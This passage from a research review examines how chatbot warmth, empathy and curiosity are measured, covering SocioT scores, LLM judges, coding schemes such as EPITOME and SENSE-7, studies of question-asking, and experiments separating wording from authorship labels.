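| **Sum** | | **2.10** | **Sum** | | **1.19** |

The ratio is 2.10 / 1.19 = 1.76, and its natural logarithm is 0.57. The sentence is 1.76 times as probable with the warm openings as with the cold ones, so it counts as mildly warm.

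The formula uses the probability of the opening and the text together. If GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "The stranger said" than to "The friend said" before any text follows, this lowers every score. This matters little when researchers compare two chatbots, but it means that a score of zero is not truly neutral.

To check the score, Cheng and colleagues had four students who were familiar with the project label 60 chatbot outputs and 60 web texts as warm or cold. The students agreed only moderately on warmth, and less than they did on how human-like a text sounded. Still, the texts they called warm had higher scores on average, and the sign of the score matched their labels more often than chance would predict. This supports using SocioT to compare large batches of replies much more than it supports trusting the score of any one reply. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training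 language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used the score to compare batches of replies and track whether training had made their models warmer, and they confirmed the change with human ratings.

SocioT measures how much a text resembles the way close people talk. Texts with high warmth scores contain more positive words and more personal pronouns, especially "you", and fewer long words and long sentences. Care often sounds different. A caring person should say "Chest pain that spreads to the arm can be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now", but GPT-2 might well rate it as more typical of an examiner than of a lover. "You're right, darling, they're all just jealous" would probably score well even if the user were about to resign over a misunderstanding. The formula doesn't include the user's message, so a tender reply gets the same score whether or not it addresses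 the right problem.

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), a study of workplace conversations, found that chatbot replies averaged 1,369 characters. With its 300-character limit, SocioT would cover roughly the first fifth of such a reply, which is where the template's sympathetic wording appears.

### Judges and coding schemes

An LLM judge can take the user's message into account. Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, tested a speech model with 38 scripted conversations. In each, a simulated user disclosed a mental health concern over seven turns and finally asked the model for something like a daily check-in. GPT-4o then read the text of each reply, along with the message before it, and gave a warmth score:

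- 0 for a neutral or professional reply
- 1 for mild warmth, such as "that sounds hard"
- 2 for clear warmth or affection, such as "I'm here for you"
- 3 for a highly intimate reply, such as "we'll always be together"

These researchers were looking for warmth that might make users dependent, so the highest score is not the best one. The scale also measures warmth by set phrases, so an attentive question with no kind words could easily get a 0.

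Because the model spoke its replies, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues also had two people listen to 30 of the conversations and rate the warmth of the voice from 0 to 3. The two listeners' scores hardly agreed (0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's text scores at 0.50, but this figure may be inflated because the researchers chose the 15 conversations with the lowest text scores and the 15 with the highest, leaving out the middle. The listeners could also hear the words, which could have influenced how they rated the voice. The text grew steadily warmer over the seven turns, but by the last turn the voice was faster, quieter and lower-pitched than at the start. A transcript can therefore be misleading about how warm a spoken conversation was.

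Other schemes break empathy into parts. EPITOME, which Sharma and colleagues developed for written support, has three. An *emotional reaction* expresses a feeling such as concern ("I'm so sorry"), an *interpretation* shows an understanding of the person's experience ("you had to look fine about it"), and an *exploration* asks about something the person has not said ("What made you nod?"). Coders grade each as absent, weak or strong. A reply can have a strong interpretation and no emotional reaction, which a single warmth score would not show.

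Suh and colleagues have the user rate each reply from 1 to 5 on seven parts, or mark a part as not applicable.

| Part | What the user rates | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | Recognises my feelings | "I can sense you're feeling anxious right now." |
| Cognitive understanding | Recognises my point of view and goals | "So your main goal is to change careers" |
| Response appropriateness | Adapts to me, including when to advise | "Would you like help identifying strategies or just talk through?" |
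| Prosocial expression | Shows concern and a wish to help | "I want to do everything I can to support you" |
| Interest | Shows curiosity and attention | "I'm genuinely curious about what led you to this point" |
| Contextual understanding | Considers my circumstances | "Because you've told me you value honesty and clarity" |
| Relational continuity | Recalls and builds on past conversations | "Last time we spoke, you mentioned a big presentation" |

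Many people would find some of these examples scripted, especially the announcement of genuine curiosity. Users also tended to rate all seven parts very similarly. Of the 2,324 replies they rated on all seven, only 8.4% were poor on one part and good on another, so users may have been giving one general verdict seven times. The scale does respond to changes in a chatbot, however. GPT-4 scored about 0.35 points higher overall when given instructions based on the seven parts, even though users did not know which version they had.

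In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) treated warmth as a possible problem. They sent models 368 messages like those people write to AI companions, such as declarations of love, and had the language model Qwen-3 grade each reply as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four traits reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and suggestions that the AI is better than people. The other four maintain boundaries: pointing the user to other people, admitting professional limits, admitting the limits of being a program, and declining a human role. Longer replies are more likely to show any of the eight traits, so a wordy model can score higher on both sets than a terse one.

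Some of these labels are more reliable than others. In *HEART* (2026), an LLM's labels for 15 support strategies matched the human consensus on 300 replies with a score of 0.86, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) reports agreement of 0.78 for sympathy, 0.61 for validation and 0.39 for encouragement. Sympathy may be easier to label because it usually comes in a recognisable phrase.

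The wording of the question also affects the result. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small language models write messages in the voice of warm or cold users, then asked the same models for their impression of the writer. When the question was "What is your impression of me?", the models were so biased towards "warm" that their accuracy was close to chance. When it was about "the author of the following text", accuracy rose to between 62% and 81%. Larger models may do better, but the question put to a judge should still refer to the writer in the third person.

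A more serious worry is that some schemes build in a counsellor's idea of good support. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) gives credit for validating emotions, paraphrasing and inviting the person to say more. It marks down unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions. A chatbot whose usual opening restates and validates what the user said earns two of the three credits, though it may lose marks for the advice that follows. A friend who says "Same thing happened to me, I was furious" loses marks for talking about themselves. These criteria may be sound for training helpers, but as a measure of whether a reply sounds genuine, they could favour the style that users complain about.

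### One reply, several verdicts

Suppose a chatbot answers the user whose presentation was rescheduled: "So you lost days of preparation and then had to look fine about it. What made you nod? I'm here whenever you want to talk it through." The results below are guesses based on each instrument's rules, not real scores.

| Instrument | Likely result |
|---|---|
| PETS | High on "showed interest in me", lower on "expressed emotions" |
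| SocioT Warmth | Above zero, because of the short words and the repeated "you" |
| 0–3 warmth judge | 2, because of "I'm here", and probably a flag for promising to be available |
| EPITOME | Strong interpretation and exploration, little or no emotional reaction |
| SENSE-7 | Good on interest and cognitive understanding if the user agrees with the paraphrase; relational continuity not applicable |
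| INTIMA | Some attempt to keep the user talking, no boundaries |

If the chatbot left out the last sentence, the warmth judge's score would probably drop to 1 or 0, while the EPITOME grades would hardly change. If it left out the question instead, its EPITOME empathy grade would fall but its INTIMA result would improve, since INTIMA can count a follow-up question as a way to keep users talking. Neither scheme is wrong, because a good question can both show interest and prolong a chat, and Kaffee and colleagues were using INTIMA to look for dependence.

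### Readers are not recipients

Most coding schemes and all LLM judges rely on a rater that took no part in the conversation. Suh and colleagues compared one such rater's judgments with users' own ratings. Over about four weeks, 109 employees of a large technology company held 695 conversations with chatbots about real tasks and problems, and rated every reply. GPT-4o then read 672 of the conversations and estimated the users' overall ratings, but its estimates correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.37.

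The users' comments help explain the gap. One user marked a chatbot down for not providing videos they had never asked for. Another gave credit for a routine disclaimer about "edge cases" because it suggested that the chatbot had considered the request from several angles. No outside reader could have guessed either reaction from the transcript. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coach people to exercise, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the deliberately unempathetic version significantly lower on all three parts of EPITOME, but some participants rated that version the most empathetic.

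According to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), language models judged empathy in text almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. The experts are outside readers too, so this shows that models can apply experts' standards, not that they can tell what a recipient felt. In *The Illusion of Empathy*, which analysed 155 conversations, GPT-4o's ratings and the users' ratings were both lower for chatbots than for human partners. But detecting an average difference between two groups is easier than predicting how one person will rate one conversation.

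Outside ratings can show how much empathy a chatbot *expresses* and whether a new version expresses more, but to learn whether anyone felt understood, researchers have to ask the people who received the replies.

### One reply is not a relationship

SocioT, the 0–3 judge and INTIMA all score one reply at a time, but users don't form their opinion of a chatbot that way. In Suh and colleagues' data, conversations with at least one reply that the user rated as poor were rated 0.66 points lower for overall empathy on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the model, the topic and the user's traits. Conversations averaged ten turns, so one bad reply could outweigh several decent ones. Part of the difference may only reflect the user's general annoyance, since the same person gave both ratings.

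An average over all replies can also mislead because users considered empathy relevant in only 46% of turns. A chatbot that expressed sympathy when asked to shorten an email would raise its average on most automatic measures, but it might irritate the user.

Some of what people value can't be seen in a single reply. One user mentioned cutting the dog's walks short and wrote that it "made me feel heard" when the chatbot brought this up later. "I'm here for you" may be welcome on a bad evening but grating by the fortieth time, yet a judge that sees each reply separately would give it a 2 every time. Even Suh and colleagues' four-week study is short compared with the months or years that some people spend with an AI companion.

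### Scores near the top of the scale

Users rated 604 of the 672 workplace conversations given to GPT-4o to read, or 90% of those, as "good" or "very good". The participants worked in technology and mostly thought well of AI, which may have raised the ratings. Readers in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study also rated the models highly. When almost all the ratings are high, it is hard to use them to tell a good reply from an excellent one.

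Scores crowded into a few levels also make a judge look more accurate than it is. GPT-4o gave exactly the right level for 49% of the conversations, but always answering "very good" would have been right for 47%. GPT-4o was within one level for 96% of them, but always answering "good" would have been within one level for 97%. The correlation of 0.37 is a fairer summary, because giving the same answer every time would earn no credit on that measure. However, crowding can lower a correlation, so GPT-4o might do better on conversations whose user ratings were more evenly spread.

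Ratings do not always bunch together. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, average PETS totals ranged from 44 to 58 out of 100 across the three groups and two kinds of problem, and individual ratings varied widely. It is unclear whether this was because of the finer scale, the participants or the short, rather plain suggestions. Researchers can also ask people to choose between two replies, which forces a decision even when both are good, but the preferred reply may still be one that nobody found sincere.

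## How curiosity is measured and how people respond to a chatbot's questions

Questions are one of the main ways a listener shows interest, but language models rarely ask them in supportive replies. Questions have also become the usual measure of curiosity because software can count them in a transcript, while curiosity itself does not appear there. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) trace this practice to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's work in the 1950s. They use "model curiosity" only for a model's visible behavior and make no claim about an inner state.

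A raw count of a chatbot's questions is a misleading measure of curiosity because it includes both "Would you like me to continue?" and "What makes you think that?", although only the second asks for the user's reasons. It also includes irrelevant questions. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) gives the example of someone telling a chatbot that their grandfather died last month. A good reply would be "I'm so sorry. Were you close to your grandfather?" The paper's basic model often gave unrelated replies such as "Do you have any pets?"

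### Early measures of inquisitiveness

See and colleagues built a chatbot whose question rate they could set in advance. They trained it on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers play invented characters and get to know each other. Each training example came with a number *z* from 0 to 10. A tenth of the examples with *z* = 1 contained a question mark, two tenths of those with *z* = 2, and so on. Once the chatbot had learned the connection, the researchers could choose one value of *z* for a whole conversation and leave the chatbot to decide where the questions went. (They also tried simply raising the probability of question words, which could produce replies such as "What???????")

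More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns and then rated it. They rated inquisitiveness by answering "How much did the user try to get to know you?" on a scale from 1 ("Didn't ask about me at all") to 4 ("Asked about me too much"), so the best score is 3.

| Speaker | Turns with a question | Inquisitiveness (best is 3) | Listening (1 to 4) | Enjoyment (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
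| Chatbot, *z* = 0 | 2.0% | 2.48 | 3.29 | 2.92 |
| Chatbot, *z* = 4 | 48.9% | 2.55 | 3.37 | 2.88 |
| Chatbot, *z* = 7 | 65.7% | 2.75 | 3.23 | 3.07 |
| Chatbot, *z* = 10, adjusted to reach its target | 99.5% | 2.94 | 3.18 | 2.84 |
| Human | 28.8% | 2.63 | 3.64 | 3.31 |

People enjoyed the version with 65.7% questions most, but the version with 48.9% seemed to listen best. These differences are small compared with the variation in individual enjoyment ratings, which was typically almost a full point. The comparison with human partners is more informative, because they asked fewer questions than most versions of the chatbot and still seemed better listeners and better company. The version that asked a question in nearly every turn came closest to the ideal score for inquisitiveness, and only 11.9% of its partners thought it asked too much. See and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers' task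 was to get to know each other, and that constant questions may be less welcome in ordinary life.

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, made inquisitiveness one of 18 qualities in a dataset called FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog). Five crowdworkers read each of 124 conversations and judged whether the system was inquisitive throughout. On a scale from 1 to 3, the chatbot Mitsuku averaged 2.35, Google's Meena 2.76 and human partners 2.88. The raters agreed well, with individual answers correlating at 0.77 with the average of the others, but the researchers had first removed outlying answers, which raises that figure.

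They also tried to automate the ratings with DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit conversations. DialoGPT takes the user's part, and the score for a conversation *c* depends on what it would probably write next:

score = Σ log P(*p* | *c*) − Σ log P(*n* | *c*)

Here *p* stands for each of a few positive remarks that the researchers wrote about the quality being scored, and *n* for each of a few negative ones. To score how interesting a reply is, for example, they compared "Wow! Very interesting" with "That's really boring". The method worked fairly well for some qualities, but for inquisitiveness the scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.14 to 0.30, depending on the version of DialoGPT. One likely reason is that people on Reddit seldom remark on how many questions someone has asked them.

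Later researchers studied the questions that models ask. In *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a² + b² = c²?* (2024), researchers told models to imagine being a person who sees a statement for the first time, and to write the five questions that would come to mind. Three models then scored the questions for qualities such as relevance and coherence. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), by Borah and two co-authors, found that models' questions were more open-ended than people's but differed less from country to country. Both papers are about how well models can imitate a curious person. A model could do this perfectly on request and still give advice without first asking a question when a user describes a bad day.

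A curiosity questionnaire written for people would have the same weakness. Given the invented item "I enjoy finding out how others think", a model might output "strongly agree" because that is a probable answer, regardless of what it asks in conversation.

### Twelve kinds of question

Borah and colleagues sort questions by purpose into six curiosity-oriented types, four ordinary types and two problematic types. The third column of the table gives their examples, and the last column gives examples invented for this report, for the user whose manager moved a presentation to Friday without asking.

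| Group | Type | Example from the paper | Example for the presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | Information gap | "What problem does it solve?" | "What were you hoping to fix before you presented?" |
| Curious | Causal or explanatory | "Why did this happen?" | "What made you nod?" |
| Curious | Exploratory | "What else might explain this?" | "What other ways are there to raise it?" |
| Curious | Reflective | "What assumptions are you making?" | "How sure are you that objecting would go badly?" |
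| Curious | Perspective-taking | "How might they interpret this?" | "How might your manager have read your silence?" |
| Curious | Counterfactual | "What if the context changed?" | "What would you have said if your manager had asked first?" |
| Ordinary | Context request | "What topic should this be about?" | "What is the presentation about?" |
| Ordinary | Clarification | "What do you mean by X?" | "Do you mean this Friday or next?" |
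| Ordinary | Task management | "What format should I use?" | "Should I draft that as an email?" |
| Ordinary | Engagement maintenance | "Would you like me to continue?" | "Do you want to talk more about this?" |
| Problematic | Privacy probing | "Can you share personal details?" | "What is your manager's full name?" |
| Problematic | Leading or steering | "Isn't this clearly best?" | "Don't you think your manager is a bully?" |

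Information-gap questions are the hardest to distinguish from context requests, because both seek something the chatbot doesn't know. Borah and colleagues count a question as curious if the answer would deepen understanding of the subject, and as ordinary if the chatbot just needs the answer to do its task. When someone is confiding in a chatbot, there may be no task, so almost any relevant question could pass as curious. The published instructions for their LLM judge list only one type for requests for missing information, so the judge apparently had to separate the two kinds when deciding whether a question was curious at all. The distinction matters because information-gap questions are among the most common curious questions.

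### How often chatbots ask curious questions

Borah and colleagues applied the taxonomy to four public conversation datasets. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT contain people's conversations with language models. In OASST1, human contributors wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Because OASST1 shows what people ask when they write as an assistant, the researchers use it for comparison rather than as evidence about models.

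Software extracted sentences that looked like questions and removed obvious mistakes, such as questions in computer code. The judge, GPT-5 mini, then used the user's previous message and the chatbot's full reply to determine whether each remaining question was really meant for the user and, if so, what type it was. A question in the dialogue of a story the user had requested, for example, would not count.

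Three people checked a sample of 260 questions. They agreed with the judge 87% of the time on whether a question was real and 92% of the time on whether it was curious. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.80 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The three agreed with one another on curiosity only 80% of the time, but that figure comes from just 20 shared questions. Most disagreements with the judge were about sensitive, leading or confusing questions, so the labels for problematic questions are probably the least reliable.

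Suppose that the software extracts 200 apparent questions from a chatbot's replies, and the judge discards 40 that the chatbot was not really asking. Of the other 160, it labels 48 as curious, 96 as ordinary, 4 as problematic and 12 as unclear. The chatbot's curiosity rate could then be any of these:

- 48 / 200 = 24% of apparent questions
- 48 / 160 = 30% of real questions
- 48 / (48 + 96) = 33% of questions that are clearly either curious or ordinary

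Borah and colleagues report that 17% to 28% of all questions were curious. The range calculated from their counts is slightly different, and it is higher if the discarded questions are excluded.

| Dataset | Apparent questions | Real questions | Curious questions | Share of apparent | Share of real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 75,543 | 50,989 | 19,755 | 26.2% | 38.7% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 202,552 | 159,918 | 33,938 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
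| ShareGPT | 28,110 | 21,462 | 6,190 | 22.0% | 28.8% |
| OASST1 (human replies) | 3,704 | 3,116 | 876 | 23.7% | 28.1% |

The share of real questions is the better measure, because a character's line in a story isn't evidence of the chatbot's interest in the user. By that measure, curious questions are a minority but not rare, at least in WildChat. The share for OASST1's human contributors fell within the models' range. Perhaps people writing as an assistant ask what they expect an assistant to ask.

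Borah and colleagues use the third formula to compare models. It gives 54% for GPT-4, 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20% for a small Llama 2 model. They warn against treating this as a ranking, because the models had different users and topics. Every model on the list first came out in 2023 or earlier, so current models may be quite different.

None of the three rates measures how often a chatbot asks questions. A chatbot that asked one question in a thousand replies would have a rate of 100% if that question was curious. For someone who wants an AI companion to take an interest in them, the number of curious questions per conversation matters at least as much as these rates.

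Most of the models' curious questions were about missing information, causes or further possibilities. Few prompted users to reflect on their own thinking or consider another person's view. Curious questions were most common after academic questions, arguments and requests for help with learning. They appeared less consistently after requests for life advice, which are closer to what people bring to an AI companion. The judge discarded role-play, a common way to use companion apps, so a character's question about the user's day might not have counted.

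### What users write after a curious question

To find out whether curious questions lead to richer conversations, Borah and colleagues matched each one with an ordinary question on the same broad topic from the same model family. They chose the ordinary question asked in the most similar circumstances, including the length of the user's previous message, the number of questions in it, the length of the chatbot's reply and the stage of the conversation. They then compared the users' next messages, adjusting statistically for remaining differences in those circumstances.

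| Change in the user's next message | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains any question (percentage points) | +2.0 | −3.5 | −1.8 (not significant) |
| Exploratory questions | +0.053 | +0.035 | +0.014 |
| Words that suggest reasoning, such as "why" | +0.165 | +0.072 | +0.084 |
| Length in words | +11.3 | +5.9 | +3.3 |
| Judge finds curiosity (percentage points) | +12.1 | +9.5 | +13.7 |

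Users wrote more after a curious question, and their messages contained more signs of reasoning, but they were not consistently more likely to ask a question back. Part of the apparent gain in engagement could come from the kind of answer each question requires. Someone who is asked "What made you nod?" will probably answer, and can do so without asking a question. That answer will probably be longer than the answer to "Do you mean this Friday or next?", and may well include "how" or "why". The judge's results are harder to explain this way, because its instructions distinguished curiosity from merely answering the chatbot. In OASST1, neither the length of the next message nor the judged curiosity changed significantly, but there were only 468 pairs.

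The comparison cannot show that the questions caused any of this, because nobody assigned them at random. A thoughtful user is likely both to prompt a thoughtful question and to write a thoughtful message afterwards. For example, a user who writes "I always nod along at work and I don't know why" makes a reflective question more likely, but is already reflecting. The matched pairs also differed in length by more than the common target of less than 0.1 standard deviations. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, users' messages before a curious question were about half a standard deviation longer than those before the matched ordinary question. In WildChat, the chatbot's replies that contained a curious question were 0.8 standard deviations longer. The adjustment helps with these measured differences, but not with unmeasured ones, such as how interested the user was in the subject.

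As a further check, the researchers used all the eligible ordinary questions and gave more weight to those that came up where a curious question had been likely. If *e* is the estimated probability of a curious question in a given situation, an ordinary question there gets the weight

*w* = *e* / (1 − *e*)

An ordinary question has a weight of 1 if it was asked where *e* was 0.5, and 0.25 if *e* was 0.2. The pattern was similar, with longer messages and more exploratory questions, but a slightly lower chance that the user asked anything. This check uses the same measured circumstances, so it also can't account for unmeasured ones.

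The increase in reasoning words was largest among users whose previous message had shown the most reasoning. Curious questions may work best on people who are already curious, or these people might have gone on reasoning anyway.

There is little sign of a lasting effect. Borah and colleagues had another judge look for curiosity in users' next five messages. Users who had received a curious question showed slightly less curiosity than other users over the first three messages, about the same in the fourth and 1.4 percentage points more in the fifth. The researchers suggest that curiosity may emerge with a delay. But all the differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the simpler reading is that they found no effect over several turns.

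### When people welcome a question

Borah and colleagues also had fifty Americans compare three replies to each of several messages: the chatbot's original answer, an ordinary question and a curious question. They chose messages from the datasets in which a user seemed uncertain, faced a dilemma or wanted to learn, and to which the chatbot had replied without asking anything. They added some messages for which a plain answer seemed enough.

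In one message, a person was considering a new career but feared regretting it. The direct answer was advice to weigh their finances, interests and skills. The ordinary question was "Would you like me to give a straightforward answer?" The curious question was about which parts of the current job would be hardest to give up, and what the person hoped a new career would make possible.

Participants most often preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural, but they more often picked the curious question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking or talking. Among curious questions, they liked reflective and exploratory ones best and causal ones least. They were most open to questions when the message was about advice, a dilemma, or creative or research work, and least open when the user wanted an explanation.

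The researchers counted a curious question as useful if it was the reply most likely to make the participant curious, if a follow-up seemed appropriate or at least optional, and if the question was not annoying, burdensome, invasive or unsafe. At least two participants and two thirds of the votes had to support rating it useful. Of 93 questions, 18 (about one in five) were useful, 39 were not and 36 were ambiguous, even though the researchers had mostly looked for places where a question might help.

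That figure may understate how well people respond to questions in real conversations. The participants had to choose between an answer and a question, but a chatbot can give a short answer and then ask something. The direct answer was also always the first option, which may have led more participants to choose it. Most importantly, the participants were reading other people's messages. A question like "What parts of your current job feel hardest to give up?" may seem like a delay to a reader but be what the person with the dilemma wants to talk about.

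A small test with GPT-5 mini suggests that it is easier to make a chatbot ask more questions than to make it ask only when needed. The researchers gave it 80 of the messages under three instructions. When told to answer directly, it asked a question in 7.5% of replies. When told to encourage curiosity, it asked a question in 97.5% of replies and a curious question in 83.8%. When told to ask only if needed, it still asked a question in 96.2%. A high rate was to be expected because a question might plausibly help with these messages, but the participants had found many such questions unnecessary.

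### Follow-up questions between people

The best experimental evidence that questions make the asker more likeable comes from human conversation. Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017), in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, had 199 pairs of strangers chat by text for 15 minutes to get to know each other. They secretly told one person in each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. Partners liked the frequent askers more, rating them 5.79 on average on a seven-point scale, against 5.31 for those who asked few questions. In a second experiment, with 169 pairs, both people were told how many questions to ask. The difference was smaller (6.02 against 5.79) and did not depend on how many questions the rater had asked.

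The researchers then sorted the questions by how they related to what the partner had said. A *follow-up question* asks more about it, such as "Have you ever been there before?" after someone mentions a planned trip to Canada. A *switch question* changes the subject, such as "What do you like doing for fun?" after someone says they work at a dry cleaner's. A *mirror question* returns the partner's own question, as in "How about you?" Follow-ups made up 41% of questions, switches 28% and mirrors 19%, and only follow-ups predicted more liking. Readers of the transcripts found people who asked more switch questions less responsive. But the researchers randomly assigned only the number of questions, not the type, so the result for follow-ups is a correlation. People may ask more follow-ups when a conversation is already going well.

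This classification does not match the one by Borah and colleagues. "Have you ever been there before?" is a simple request for a fact and might not count as curious. "What assumptions do you make about friendship?" would count as curious but could be unrelated to anything the person said. Someone who has just confided in a chatbot may care more about whether its question follows up on what they said than whether it is deep.

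In a third study, of speed dates, people who asked more follow-up questions received more offers of a second date. But when the psychologists Kluger and Malloy reanalysed the speed dates in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* (2019), they found that people who asked more follow-up questions also tended to ask more switch questions, and that men who asked more questions tended to get fewer offers. Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues (2019) replied in *It helps to ask* that the critics had tested the wrong variables. The dispute does not extend to the two experiments, which the reanalysis did not cover. A later notice, *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"*, reports that an independent audit found minor reporting errors and confirmed all of the paper's conclusions.

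Huang and colleagues also had 612 people read the conversations from the second experiment. These readers did not like the frequent askers any more than the others, and did not expect the askers' partners to like them more. If anything, they preferred the people who had *answered* many questions. This is a reason to doubt any study in which outsiders judge a chatbot's questions, including the survey by Borah and colleagues. The askers did not foresee the benefit either, so developers may also misjudge how many questions are welcome.

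A question can also make someone seem less sincere. In *Boomerasking*, Yeomans and Brooks describe people who ask "How was your weekend?", let the other person answer and then announce that their own was amazing. According to The Psychologist, people who do this expect to seem interested but come across as egocentric and insincere. A chatbot could plausibly make a similar impression if it asked "What made you nod?" and then offered the same breathing exercise whatever the user answered.

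### Intrusive questions and closing offers

People say they value a conversation partner who takes an interest. In *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019), an interview study with nearly the same title as See and colleagues' paper, one participant described good listening between people as "being interested in what the other person is saying". For *Social and Emotional Etiquette of Chatbots*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2020) interviewed 18 people, who wanted a chatbot that would share their good news, "ask what happened" and give feedback that was "not just generic". None had used a chatbot made for open-ended conversation, so they were describing what they hoped for. Svikhnushina and Pu also review several earlier studies in which users of existing chatbots saw little need for social behaviour.

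In the same interviews, participants expected a chatbot to get to know them gradually, and thought that very positive replies from a near stranger would be awkward. One recalled that service in the United States had been "extremely warm and welcoming, to the point that I found it intrusive". Whether a question is appropriate may therefore depend on how long someone has used the chatbot. A companion might reasonably ask "Does this remind you of how your father treated you?" after a user has talked about their father for a year, but the same question might be presumptuous in a first conversation.

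Survey researchers have rules for avoiding some of these problems. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) instructs a language model interviewer to ask one question at a time, connect it to the previous answer where possible, suggest no answers, pass no judgement and move on if the person doesn't know. An AI companion could adopt most of these rules. The invented reply about nodding breaks two of them, since it asks "What made you nod?" and then adds a second question that offers two possible answers. A friend might well talk like that, but a user who is upset may find one open question easier to answer.

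Questions that keep a conversation going are harder to judge, because developers may count a longer chat as a success. *Let's Get Personal* (2023) describes how the developers of Athena, a chatbot that competed for Amazon's Alexa Prize, inserted prepared questions, such as "would you rather" choices, into conversations. They report that these questions extended the discussion of a topic by four turns, and argue that exchanging opinions feels more intimate and makes users more satisfied. The extra turns could mean that people were enjoying themselves, or only that they answered out of politeness. Borah and colleagues warn against using their work simply to make conversations longer.

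Closing offers such as "Would you like me to continue?" belong to the engagement-maintenance type, which was one of the largest groups of ordinary questions in WildChat. Some are useful. Halfway through a long explanation, the user may need to say whether to go on, and "Do you want help wording a message to your manager?" offers something specific. But "I'm here if you want to talk more. Would you like to?" could follow any message, and it may seem scripted because it regularly appears at the end of replies. Some users in the Elon University survey thought their chatbot wanted to keep them talking, but the survey did not link that impression to closing offers.

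Borah and colleagues' survey does not show how people react to such offers either. Its ordinary questions included both closing offers and requests for task details, and each appeared in place of an answer, not after one. Participants also gave a single yes-or-no response on whether the curious question was annoying, burdensome, invasive or unsafe, so a "yes" could mean any of these. A better test would give people the same replies with and without a closing offer, in their own conversations, over several weeks.

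## What changes when people know the words come from a machine

If readers are always told truthfully who wrote a reply, an experiment cannot separate the effect of the words from the effect of knowing their source, because every chatbot reply is labeled as a chatbot's. Some researchers therefore mislead their participants. They collect replies from people and from a chatbot, then tell some readers of each reply that a person wrote it and others that a chatbot did.

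Crossing the real author with the stated author in this way gives four average ratings. The *wording effect* is the average for the chatbot's text minus the average for the human text, across both labels. The *label effect* is the average under the human label minus the average under the AI label, across both kinds of text. If the label changes the ratings of chatbot text more than those of human text, or less, the two effects *interact*. The arithmetic also shows what an honest comparison measures:

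rating of AI text labelled AI − rating of human text labelled human = wording effect − label effect

A chatbot can therefore write the better-liked text and still come out level with people, or behind them, once everyone knows who wrote what.

### Chatbot and physician replies

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, used this design with 65 health questions from the Reddit forum AskDocs. An earlier study had collected a physician's reply and a ChatGPT reply to each. The analysis covered 1,454 people, who each imagined having asked one of the questions and rated one reply to it. Their average ratings of empathy, from 1 to 5, were:

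| Real author | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| **Wording effect** | **1.07** | **0.97** | |

On average, ChatGPT's wording raised ratings by 1.02 points and the physician label raised them by 0.30. The label's effects on the two sources' wording (0.35 and 0.25 points) did not differ significantly, so there was no sign that its effect depended on who wrote the text. When the labels were accurate, ChatGPT still scored 0.72 points higher than the physicians (3.30 against 2.58). Ratings of quality, trust, liking and overall goodness followed the same pattern.

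Ruben and colleagues also report partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains after setting aside the other factors. It was 0.60 for the real author and 0.17 for the stated one, both large by the usual standards. But they seem to have compared average ratings for each question, which cancels out many of the differences between individual readers, so the shares would probably be much smaller for individual ratings. A simpler comparison of the two sets of replies gave a smaller gap, 3.25 against 2.60, with a standardised difference of 0.56.

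Trained students who did not know who had written each reply coded the replies on 3-point scales, to see what readers might be responding to. The physicians' replies seemed far more hurried (2.42 against 1.11). ChatGPT's contained more validation (1.81 against 1.19) and more collaborative language (2.37 against 1.42), which fits the well-liked template that Gueorguieva and colleagues found. But many readers would probably find the physician warmer in one pair of replies, to a 28-year-old who feared a heart defect. The physician wrote "YOU are not a statistic", while ChatGPT called the anxiety "understandable" and suggested a mental health professional.

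The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, so they may well write differently to their own patients. Ruben and colleagues also left out replies that asked for more information, so their results provide no evidence about curiosity. They kept only participants who passed several checks, including remembering the stated author, which left 978 people in the groups told "physician" and 476 in those told "chatbot". If the groups started out equal in size, the checks excluded many more people from the chatbot groups, perhaps because they did not notice or believe the label. The remaining physician and chatbot groups may therefore not be comparable.

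### Crisis responders and the pooled health studies

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared GPT-4 with crisis responders, a harder test than comparing it with hurried volunteers. Five responders from a Toronto helpline wrote replies to ten descriptions of good and bad experiences, and GPT-4 replied to the same descriptions. In the main experiment with these replies, 247 people read pairs of them and rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5.

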